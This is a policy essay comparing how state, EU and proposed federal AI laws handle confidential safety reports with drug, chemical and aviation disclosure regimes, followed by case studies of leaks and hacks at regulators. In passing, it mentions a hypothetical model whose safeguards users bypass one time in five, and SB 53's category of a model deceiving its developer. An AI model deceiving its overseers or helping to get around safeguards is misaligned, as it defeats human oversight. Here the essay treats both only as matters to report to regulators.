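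The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* makes the most direct argument for legal protection. It warns that a company might not alert the authorities to a dangerous capability for fear that its trade secrets would leak. But none of these proposals combines a duty to submit, a criminal penalty for leaks and a check on secrecy claims. The full case for the statute rests mostly on the example of how drugs and chemicals are regulated.

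### What federal law already covers

Congress would not need a new law to bind federal AI staff. The Trade Secrets Act already covers CAISI's testers. It would also cover a new AI regulator's staff from their first day, including any university researcher the regulator appointed as a special government employee.

With section 1905 alone, an AI regulator would be able to keep companies' secrets but would have to rely on companies to share them voluntarily. A new statute could give the regulator the power to demand test reports, a procedure for checking secrecy claims and authority to publish warnings. It could also bind contractors, private evaluators and former officials.

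### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a frontier developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security from the documents it must publish. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full text for five years, but it does not have to send that text to anyone. The attorney general could presumably obtain it in an investigation, but would first need some reason to suspect what had been redacted.

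Other information goes to the state in confidence. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office must limit access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. All frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents," normally within 15 days. The state's Public Records Act does not apply to the summaries, the incident reports, or reports from employee whistleblowers. Officials may share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The public will get an anonymized annual summary of incidents, starting in 2027.

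The legislature justified these exemptions by saying that publication could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. It did not mention competition. But the exemptions cover whole reports, whether or not anything in them is dangerous or commercially valuable. Developers do not have to claim or justify secrecy, and the exemptions never expire.

The exemption's protection for developers is also limited because it lets officials refuse a request for the report but does not forbid them to talk about it. SB 53 provides civil penalties of up to $1 million for developers that break its rules, but none for officials who leak the report.

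New York's RAISE Act was stricter before it was amended. The version signed in December 2025 required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and the attorney general, and to hire an independent auditor every year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). On March 27, 2026, the governor signed amendments (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026) that brought the law closer to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The final version has no audit requirement (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

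New York's final grounds for redaction are much the same as California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that developers must explain redactions where possible and keep the unredacted information for five years. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The state's general public-records law lets agencies withhold business information if its release would substantially injure the company's competitive position. That standard is closer to the old *National Parks* test than to *Argus Leader*.

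Illinois kept the auditor requirement in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, under which large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may read unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may forbid notes and copies, require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and impose confidentiality terms. The auditor's duty of secrecy therefore comes from a contract that the developer writes, and the act has no penalty for an auditor who breaks it.

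State officials see less than the auditor does. The developer sends them a redacted audit report, and if they ask for access, they are entitled only to a redacted version. Yet the act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from the Illinois public-records law, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. The same list of exemptions covers employee reports made "under Section 30," although the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20 and Section 30 does not concern employees. A court would probably correct such an obvious error, but an engineer deciding whether to write to the attorney general shouldn't have to rely on that.

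The laws that California and Illinois enacted have no procedure for contesting a redaction and no public-interest limit on trade secrecy. Hattingh had found the same faults in the 2025 drafts.

The employee provisions are more useful. In both states, a developer may not use a contract to stop certain employees from telling the authorities about a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe. Unlike the federal immunity in section 1833(b), this protection applies even if the employee does not suspect that anyone has broken the law. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only reports to officials or certain people within the company.

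### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is closer to a real confidentiality statute. Article 78 requires the European Commission, national authorities, the private bodies that certify AI systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It expressly protects trade secrets and source code, with exceptions from EU trade secrets law, such as for exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. Other articles extend this protection to what developers of general-purpose models submit.

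Article 78 also allows the authorities to request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must have adequate cybersecurity and must delete the data once they no longer need them. No American drug or chemical law has a comparable duty to delete. Such a duty makes particular sense for AI, because a regulator can't leak data it no longer has. But the regulator may later want the data, for example to check whether an old model showed the same fault as a new one.

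The authorities may still warn each other and the public about dangers, and may share secrets with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to adequate confidentiality terms. Article 78 leaves penalties for leaks to EU and national law, so the consequences for a leaker depend partly on which authority the leaker works for. It also has no procedure for claiming secrecy, so a developer need not give reasons, and nobody has to check whether the information was secret.

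### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill of 2026 is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and license private evaluators to assess the largest developers.

The bill improves on the state laws in several ways. A developer that redacts a published report would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. Only staff with a specific need to know could see incident reports and reports on catastrophic risk. Developers could impose security rules on the licensed evaluators, but those rules would have to be "narrowly tailored," and the evaluator would have to describe any material limit on its access. If the federal attorney general or a participating state attorney general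 thought a redaction in an evaluator's report was too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. The bill does not specify what happens if the Under Secretary agrees, but presumably the developer would have to publish a corrected version or risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The bill's confidentiality provisions have gaps. They exempt evaluators' reports and supporting materials from FOIA, but not incident reports or developers' unredacted submissions. Even the exemption for evaluators' reports may be defective, because the bill cites FOIA as a whole. FOIA's Exemption 3, reproduced in the *Statutory Appendix* to a Supreme Court filing, covers a secrecy law passed since 2009 only if that law "specifically cites to this paragraph." A court might still give effect to what Congress plainly meant, and Exemption 4 would protect much of the material anyway, but citing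 Exemption 3 in the bill would remove the doubt.

The provisions on reporting and evaluation also create no criminal penalty for leaks. Section 1905 would bind the Under Secretary's staff, but not the private evaluators, who would see the most, or the state attorneys general, who could sign up to receive incident reports and evaluators' findings. The bill would protect evaluators from most lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. Read literally, this protection could cover an evaluator whose carelessness let someone steal the model, unless the conduct was willful.

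### Seven points of comparison

The table sets the AI laws and the FRONTIER Act beside drug and chemical law.

| | Drugs | Chemicals | State AI laws | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies submit information? | Yes, including full trial data | Yes | Incident reports and some summaries | Yes, and more on request | Yes, including unredacted reports |
| Who judges a secrecy claim? | FDA, usually when someone requests the record | EPA, which must review many claims | The developer | No set procedure | The developer, with federal review of some redactions |
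| Must the company give reasons? | Usually only if someone requests the record | Yes, with exempt categories | Yes, for redactions, where it safely can | No | Yes, for redactions |
| Does protection expire? | No fixed date, but approval opens much of the file | After ten years for most claims that need reasons | No | No, but authorities must delete data they no longer need | No |
| What can never be secret? | Little, though the FDA must publish the basis of some approvals | Most health and safety studies, minus process details | Nothing listed | Nothing listed, but warnings are allowed | Nothing listed |
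| Are outside reviewers bound? | Yes, as temporary federal employees | Yes, by the same crime as officials | In Illinois, by the developer's terms | Yes, by Article 78 | Mainly by the developer's terms |
| What is the penalty for a leak? | Up to a year in prison | Up to a year in prison | None in the California and Illinois acts | Left to EU and national law | Section 1905 for federal staff |

The state laws compare badly with those governing the FDA and the EPA, partly because they have a different purpose. They mainly require developers to publish documents, and treat secrecy as an exception. The FDA and the EPA mainly collect information for their own use and then decide how much to release. The exception in a state law can be short, because the state doesn't hold most of the secrets and so can't leak them. But the state also lacks the information it needs to tell whether developers are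 honest in what they publish.

Chemical law is the better model on most of the seven points, especially the duty to give reasons in advance and the use of a single crime to cover both officials and outsiders. Drug law is better on the first point because the FDA gets the underlying data as well as the company's summary. Neither is a suitable model for expiry. An AI statute might protect a secret for two or three years and let the developer renew the claim with new reasons.

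### One test report under three systems

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can guide someone with basic laboratory training through much of the work of making a biological weapon. The test report contains four things:

- the conclusion that the model has crossed the developer's own danger threshold
- transcripts of the model's most useful answers
- a new training technique that the testers used to bring out the model's full ability
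- the finding that users can get around the model's safeguards in one attempt out of five

Under SB 53, the developer would not have to report this as a critical safety incident, because the definition requires actual harm or injury, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test. The Office of Emergency Services would get a summary if the assessment concerned internal use, and the public would get another when the developer released the model, but neither would see the report itself.

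Federal officials could not classify the report while it was on the developer's servers. If the developer volunteered a copy, perhaps through the review that Executive Order 14409 set up, officials could classify that copy and their own analysis of it. Classification would suit the transcripts well but not the failure rate of the safeguards. Hospitals and software companies considering the model would have good reason to know that rate, and officials could not discuss it with a biologist who had no clearance.

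With an NDA, the developer could give the whole report to an outside evaluator the same week. The evaluator might repeat the test and find that the safeguards fail more often than the developer thought. If the contract required the developer to approve anything the evaluator published, the developer could block a public warning. The developer could also decline to share the next report.

Under the proposed statute, the developer would have to send the regulator the full report before releasing the model. Suppose the developer claimed secrecy for the transcripts, the training technique and the failure rate, and a company officer certified the reasons. The regulator would show everything to two university biologists, who would face prison if they leaked it. The regulator would probably accept the claim for the training technique, because a competitor could use it at once. It should reject the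 claim for the failure rate, because the developer's real worry is losing customers. After giving the developer notice and time to sue, the regulator could publish the rate.

The transcripts show why Congress should not simply copy chemical law. They have little value to a competitor, so they might not be trade secrets. If the statute barred secrecy for health and safety studies, as chemical law mostly does, the regulator might have to publish instructions for making a weapon. An AI statute would need a separate ground for withholding information that could help someone cause mass harm. The regulator would have to check those claims too, or developers would use this ground to hide embarrassing facts. Federal officials could also classify the transcripts, and might still need to with the statute in place.

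The statute handles this report better than the alternatives, mainly because it allows different pages to be treated differently. But it is the slowest of the three. The evaluator under an NDA could be testing the safeguards while the regulator was still arguing with the developer about what to publish.

### Where AI differs from drugs and chemicals

Someone who steals a drug's formula still needs a factory, and FDA approval to sell the copy in the United States, while someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run the model. Nobody can recall the copied weights, and imprisoning the official who leaked them would not bring them back. The threat of prison also would not deter a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the regulator's network.

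This is a strong argument against giving a regulator the weights, but a regulator seldom needs its own copy. Officials can test a model on the developer's computers and read sensitive documents in the developer's offices, a condition that Illinois lets developers impose on auditors. The argument is weaker against submitting test results and safety plans, which are sensitive but would not let a thief run the model. It would be sensible for the regulator to meet the security standards that Mitch and colleagues propose for developers, which aim to withstand attacks by foreign states.

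The same danger is a reason to require developers to report thefts. In California and Illinois, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could therefore lose a dangerous model to criminals and have no duty under either provision to tell the state until someone was hurt. The FRONTIER Act would remove that condition.

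Separating a safety result from a company's methods is harder with AI than with chemicals. A test score may reveal to competitors what a developer is working on, and a short description of a test can sometimes give away the whole method, as in Hattingh's example of a clever safety test.

Chemical law offers part of the answer. Much as the EPA removes process details from toxicity studies, an AI regulator could publish the capability it had tested, the result and its confidence in that result, and leave out the training technique that produced it. Sometimes even that would reveal too much. Outside reviewers would then have to judge the method on the public's behalf, and the public would have to trust them. This is a real cost, though a smaller one than under the state laws, which let the developer redact the method without any outsider having to judge whether it works. (Illinois's auditors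 check whether the developer has complied with the act, which is a narrower question.)

Few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and most of their possible employers compete with one another. A reviewer who has learned that an expensive line of research failed cannot forget it when she takes a job at another developer. She might advise her new colleagues to try something else without ever disclosing what she learned, and prosecutors would find it almost impossible to prove that she had used it.

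The statute should at least cover people after they leave the regulator, as the Toxic Substances Control Act appears to. It should also forbid them to use a secret for their own advantage, as section 301(j) does for drugs. ARI would also restrict moves between examiners' jobs and the companies they examine, and would regularly rotate examination teams. A long ban on working for developers would protect secrets better but might leave the regulator without qualified candidates. It may be wiser to limit what each reviewer sees, so that the person who checks biological safeguards never reads about training methods. Engineers who move between developers already carry much the same knowledge with them, so the problem isn't unique to government.

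Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think the US government lacks both technical expertise and regulatory capacity in this area. An agency without that expertise gains little from test reports it cannot understand, and it will tend to accept every trade secret claim because it cannot tell secrets from common knowledge. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the Act for the shortcoming named in the essay's title.

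Requiring developers to give reasons reduces the problem, because the regulator only has to judge their explanation of why disclosure would hurt them. Outside reviewers reduce it further, but both measures need money and staff, as the EPA's backlog suggests. Illinois will charge large developers for the whole cost of administering its law. The FRONTIER Act's fees would cover only registering developers, so reviewing redactions would depend on what Congress chose to spend. Of the objections, this one seems the most likely to make a statute fail in practice.

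AI developers release models far faster than drug companies finish trials, and the rules can go out of date as quickly as the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have applied only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power. Shortly after the veto in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers by reasoning for longer first. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly would have fallen outside the bill. A statute that listed exactly which test results to submit could become outdated in the same way. ARI would set broad categories in the law and leave the details to regulations, which officials can change faster, though still not very fast.

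Carpenter and Ezell identify a deeper difference, which is that drug regulators usually know where to look for harm, while regulators know much less about what could go wrong with a frontier model. Drug regulators have studied liver damage for decades, for example, and can estimate how often a drug will cause it. Not knowing the likely harms makes it hard to decide whether to approve a frontier model, but it is a weaker reason not to collect information, because a regulator that doesn't yet know which dangers matter has more need to see what developers are finding.

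A statute that requires developers to submit reports, but not to wait for approval, would avoid much of the delay that people fear from an FDA for AI. But it would give up the FDA's main source of power. A drug company sends complete data because it can't sell the drug otherwise. A developer that could release its model anyway would face only a penalty for an incomplete report. In California that penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company it covers. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the FRONTIER Act's penalty could grow by $1 million a day. Penalties on that scale would give a large developer much more reason to submit a complete report.

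## Do agencies keep the secrets, and does secrecy make companies report more?

The case for a confidentiality statute assumes that agencies mostly keep companies' secrets, and that companies tell a regulator more when they can count on this. A developer that expects its report to leak has a reason to leave things out, even if the penalty for an incomplete report is heavy. Anyone who doubts that agencies keep secrets will want them to hold as little information as possible. It is also unclear what the public gets in return for secrecy if it doesn't lead companies to report more.

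### Posted by mistake

On August 21, 2000, the FDA approved Unithroid, a thyroid disease tablet made by Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, a small New York company. The next day, the FDA posted the company's manufacturing secrets on the agency's website. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2005), the company's application gave the order in which it added the ingredients, the steps for forming the tablets and the way it processed the active ingredient. The company discovered the posting on December 18 and demanded its removal. The FDA took down some of the material on January 12 and the rest on January 23, five months after posting it.

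The company sued for more than $1.3 billion. It had expected a large share of the market, because the FDA had told makers of older, unapproved thyroid tablets to get approval by a deadline. But the FDA extended the deadline twice, and competitors kept selling. A district court blamed the company's losses on the extensions and dismissed the case. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit revived the claims for misappropriation of trade secrets and breach of a confidential relationship.

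The appeal allowed the company to sue over the leak but did not establish that the government owed it anything. Proving the loss would have been hard. The FDA said it had checked competitors' applications and found that none had used the company's information. The company's own estimate of its loss assumed that it and one other manufacturer would have split 90 percent of the market, and the district court thought this was possible only if the FDA had met its deadline.

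Section 1905 could have done little here. Prosecutors would have had to show that whoever posted the file knew the law forbade it. The company's complaint called the disclosure deliberate in one place, but also alleged that the FDA believed it was an accident. The threat of prison may make officials more careful, but it can't deter someone who thinks the file is safe to publish. Asking Jerome Stevens to review the file first would probably have prevented the disclosure, and drug companies now want the chance to review rejection letters before the FDA posts them.

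Officials may also reveal secrets during ordinary work. Vanda Pharmaceuticals accuses FDA officials of disclosing its confidential information to companies seeking approval for generic copies of its drugs. In a preliminary ruling, the US Court of Federal Claims (2024) said that nobody had brought a case quite like it before. Crowell & Moring's *Does Government Disclosure of a Company's Trade Secrets Amount to an Unlawful Taking Under the Fifth Amendment?* explains that the court let Vanda pursue its takings claim but rejected its claim that the FDA had broken an implied contract. The court also ruled that Vanda had missed the six-year deadline to sue over disclosures to one of the generic makers. Vanda still had to prove its allegations and to show that the secrets were its own, since the FDA had apparently proposed some of the specifications during the approval process.

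Agencies need staff to check files before releasing them. Ropes & Gray's *Protecting Trade Secrets in FDA Submissions from FOIA Disclosure* (2025) warned that mass layoffs at the FDA would probably leave it with fewer resources for reviewing records requests. The agency could respond by taking longer over each request, which would not endanger a company's secrets, or by checking it less carefully, which would.

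### The chemist who traded on drug decisions

Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist since 1996, had a password for the internal system that tracks new drug applications. From 2006 to 2011 he used it to check the progress of applications, buying a company's shares when the news was good and betting against them when it was bad. He traded through accounts belonging to relatives and acquaintances, including his son. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former FDA Chemist Sentenced to 60 Months in Prison for Insider Trading*, his profits and avoided losses came to $3,776,152.

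Liang pleaded guilty to securities fraud and making false statements. He was not convicted under section 1905, which fit the case poorly because it punishes disclosure, and Liang mostly needed to keep the information to himself. Section 301(j) bans using secrets for personal advantage, but it covers methods and processes, and the likely fate of a drug application is neither. Liang's five-year sentence was also far longer than the one-year maximum under section 1905.

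Liang made the false statements on the financial disclosure forms he had to file each year. On the form he signed in February 2010, he left out about $1,040,000 he had made from illegal trades the year before. The forms depended on his honesty, and he traded for more than four years before prosecutors charged him.

In another case, the Securities and Exchange Commission accused Gordon Johnston, a former deputy director of the FDA's generic drugs office, of tricking an old colleague. According to the Pink Sheet's *Insider Trading Bull's-Eye*, Johnston had joined a trade association and was secretly working for a hedge fund when the colleague shared information about a generic version of Lovenox, a blood thinner. If the accusation was right, Section 1905 is weak against both of them, because Johnston had already left the government and the colleague who still worked there did not know what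 the information was for.

An AI regulator's staff would face a similar temptation, since news that officials had found a serious fault in a model could move the share prices of its developer and the developer's suppliers. A ban on using secrets for personal gain would therefore have to cover the regulator's own pending decisions as well as what developers submit.

### Break-ins at regulators

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, failed to protect three companies' secrets in a cyberattack it disclosed in December 2020. The EMA said the hackers mainly wanted data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines and breached only one computer application. BioPharm International's *EMA Launches Investigation into Cyberattack* (2020) reports that the hackers reached documents from the regulatory submission for Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine, and that BioNTech said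 nobody had broken into either company's own systems. *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021) adds that Moderna acknowledged a similar loss.

In January 2021 some of the documents appeared online, including internal EMA emails about evaluating the vaccines. The EMA first said that the hackers had manipulated some of the correspondence. It later explained that the individual emails were genuine, but that the hackers had combined messages from different people and added titles, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Its statements gave more attention to this risk than to any advantage for competitors. The agency could at least point readers to its published assessments of the vaccines. A regulator that had not published its reasons would have found it harder to answer a misleading selection of its emails.

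The American case involved information that could help a terrorist. High-risk chemical plants had to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) which dangerous chemicals they held, how they stored them, where their security was weak and what they were doing about it. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* describes the database of these submissions as holding some of the country's most sensitive industrial information. In January 2024 a hacker broke into a device connected to the database, installed a tool for sending the device commands, and used the tool several times over two days.

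In June, CISA (2024) told the companies that its completed investigation had found no evidence that the hacker had taken data or moved beyond the device. It said that it had encrypted all the information and that the hacker could not have seen the keys. But in April, the Department of Homeland Security had told Congress that the system was "antiquated" and gave limited visibility, so CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence." The department's notice, which Grassley (2025) attached to a letter demanding more answers, also said that investigators had found copies of the encryption keys in the same environment, though CISA thought the hacker could not have seen them.

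CISA may have learned more between April and June. But the June letter did not mention how little the agency could see, and a company deciding whether to redesign its security would have wanted to know that.

CISA has expertise in cybersecurity. On January 19, four days before the intrusion began, it ordered other federal agencies to address flaws in the software that the hacker later exploited, and it said it had quickly complied itself. The hacker also compromised a second CISA system, which holds information about critical infrastructure. CISA now helps run the government's review of frontier AI models.

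CISA still held data it had collected from June 2007 to July 2023 when the hacker broke in, six months after collection ended. If a rule like the EU AI Act's had required the agency to delete information it no longer needed, there could have been much less to steal.

Other regulators still have trouble keeping their systems secure. *US Federal Insurance Regulator Confirms Data Breach Via Oracle Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports that an attacker used a previously unknown software flaw to enter the systems of the NAIC, an association that sets standards for American insurance regulation.

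Prison terms for officials would not have stopped any of these hackers. Such penalties could have prevented Liang's trading if the law had covered it, and they might deter an official from selling a formula to a competitor, the danger that defenders of section 1905 usually have in mind. None of the cases here involved a proven sale like this, though such sales may be the hardest leaks to detect.

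### Counting the leaks

Morten found in 2023 that officials had apparently never gone to prison or lost their jobs under section 1905, and prosecutors rarely charge anyone with violating it. These facts don't show how many secrets agencies have lost. Judging how well each agency keeps secrets would require its yearly number of unauthorized disclosures, the cause of each, and the number of confidential files it held, since a few leaks from millions of files is a better record than the same number from a few hundred.

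It would also help to know who discovered each leak and how long it took. Jerome Stevens found its secrets on the FDA's website nearly four months after the agency had posted them. The figures would be least complete for leaks by insiders, who have reason to hide them, so investigators would also have to audit a sample of the records of who opened which files.

Existing breach-reporting rules are a poor substitute because they mostly cover personal data. The Department of Homeland Security told Congress that the chemical-security break-in was a "major incident" after determining that it involved personal information. The database held details of 506,191 people whom plants had submitted for vetting. A break-in that exposed only the plants' security weaknesses might have led to much less reporting. An AI statute could require the regulator to notify a developer promptly when its information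 leaks, and to publish the total number of leaks each year.

### Reports that nobody has to file

A promise of secrecy should matter most when reporting is voluntary, because a company that doubts the promise can send nothing. In *Critical Mass* (1992), a nuclear industry group had voluntarily given safety reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission not publish them. The D.C. Circuit let the commission withhold the reports, partly because the group could otherwise have stopped sending them. When the law compels a report, the regulator will at least receive something, though secrecy can still affect how frankly the company writes it.

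Aviation has the best-known voluntary reporting system. In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976, NASA took over collecting the reports.

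Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it some other way. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976.

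The large number of reports to NASA is weak evidence about trade secrets. The people who report are individuals worried about their careers, and they get anonymity, protection from punishment and an independent recipient together, so the total can't show how much secrecy contributes. The reports also can't show how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't report it.

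A separate 1996 law is closer to what AI developers might want. It forbids the FAA to disclose safety information that airlines and others provide voluntarily, if the agency's head finds that disclosure would discourage them from providing it and that withholding it is consistent with safety. Airlines share flight recorder data under this kind of protection. But they also benefit directly from sharing, because they learn from each other's near misses and because one airline's crash frightens other airlines' passengers. AI developers have some of the same interest in avoiding a disaster, but their test results reveal more about their future products than flight data reveals about an airline's.

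The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 gives companies even stronger protection. A company that runs a power grid or a pipeline can volunteer information about its weaknesses to the Department of Homeland Security. If it marks the information properly, officials may not release it under FOIA or state public-records laws. If it also submitted the information in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. A federal official who knowingly discloses the information without authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal, much as under section 1905.

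Companies were slow to take up the offer. The GAO reported that the department had received around 290 submissions by January 2006, after accepting them for about two years. It also reported that companies needed to know what information the government wanted, how the government would use it, who would see it and what they would gain by sharing it.

The figure is limited evidence because a single submission might describe one pump or a whole network, the program was new, and nobody knows how many companies would have submitted information without the promise of confidentiality. It still counts against the idea that a criminal penalty for leaks is enough to get companies to report. Unlike the pilots who report to NASA, many infrastructure companies apparently did not know what they would get in return.

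### Crash reports and what companies leave out

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It planned to publish the reports, but let companies claim confidentiality for the system's version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The agency would still see the full text. Morten thinks NHTSA should issue a formal regulation to give the sharing of these data a stronger legal basis.

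The order produced a lot of reports quickly. In its first release, covering July 2021 to mid-May 2022, NHTSA counted 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving more fully automated systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, but it had a great many cars with driver assistance on the road, and its cars send crash data back to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often had to wait for a customer to complain. The count therefore doesn't show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous or that Tesla was the most candid company.

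Tesla routinely marked its written accounts of crashes as confidential, so the public could see that a crash had happened but not how the company explained it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, generally left its accounts readable. The contrast suggests that a crash description is not inherently a trade secret. But California already published crash reports from companies testing driverless cars, so Waymo had less left to keep secret, and the two companies also sold different things.

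For a regulator, it matters more whether the unredacted version is complete. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of one of Cruise's driverless cars, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its early reports to NHTSA, although it could have claimed confidentiality for the written account. In 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

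Boeing's dealings with the FAA also suggest that confidentiality doesn't guarantee honest reporting. Hundreds of people died in two crashes of its 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight control software involved in the crashes, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Boeing had little reason to fear that the FAA would reveal its secrets. Morten recounts that even after the crashes, the agency resisted giving the company's technical submissions to Flyers Rights, a passengers' group that sued for them and lost in district court.

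Cruise and Boeing seem to have worried about what the regulator would do with the truth, and a promise not to tell competitors doesn't address that fear. The aviation system addresses it for individual pilots by limiting punishment. An AI regulator could likewise limit punishment for developers who honestly report near misses, but it could hardly promise to ignore a dangerous model because the developer disclosed the danger.

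Two scandals can't show how often companies hide information, and we know about both only because the concealment failed. The NHTSA order also has no comparison group, since every manufacturer reporting under it could claim confidentiality.

### What the banks did after a leak

The closest thing to a direct test came from banking. According to S&P Global, hackers had access to emails at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest American banks, from May 2023 to February 2025, when Microsoft alerted the agency. They may have reached more than 150,000 emails, including "highly sensitive information" about banks' financial condition, according to Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack*.

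Within days of the news that the OCC had been hacked, JPMorgan and Bank of New York Mellon had stopped sending it information electronically, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Bank of America also paused some electronic sharing, according to S&P Global. Banking Dive reported that the OCC was still working out what the hackers had seen when its acting head drafted a letter to bank chief executives that week.

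A leak can quickly change how companies deal with a regulator, even one they are legally required to answer. It is less clear whether the OCC learned less. The banks objected to how the information was sent, and they could have delivered the same facts on paper or let examiners read them at the banks' offices. They were also worried about hackers, so harsher penalties for officials who disclose secrets would not have reassured them.

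### How to measure candor

The number of reports is a poor measure of candor because it rises both when companies become more candid and when more things go wrong. A researcher would need an independent record of what each company knew, and could then compare the share that reached the regulator before and after the promise of secrecy changed.

Some recent changes might make it possible to test whether secrecy makes companies report more. FDA reviewers could compare applications with the underlying trial records to see whether companies left out more after the agency began publishing rejection letters. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025, removing companies' legal protection, and officials could check how many threats companies reported in that time. Six weeks is short, though, and companies that expected Congress to renew the law might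 have kept reporting as usual.

AI may be easier to study than either, because developers' computers keep detailed logs of the tests they run. A regulator with inspection powers could pick tests at random from those logs and check whether the developer had fully reported the results. If it also protected some categories of information more strongly than others, and changed which ones over time, it could find out whether secrecy leads developers to report more than they would under the duty to report alone.
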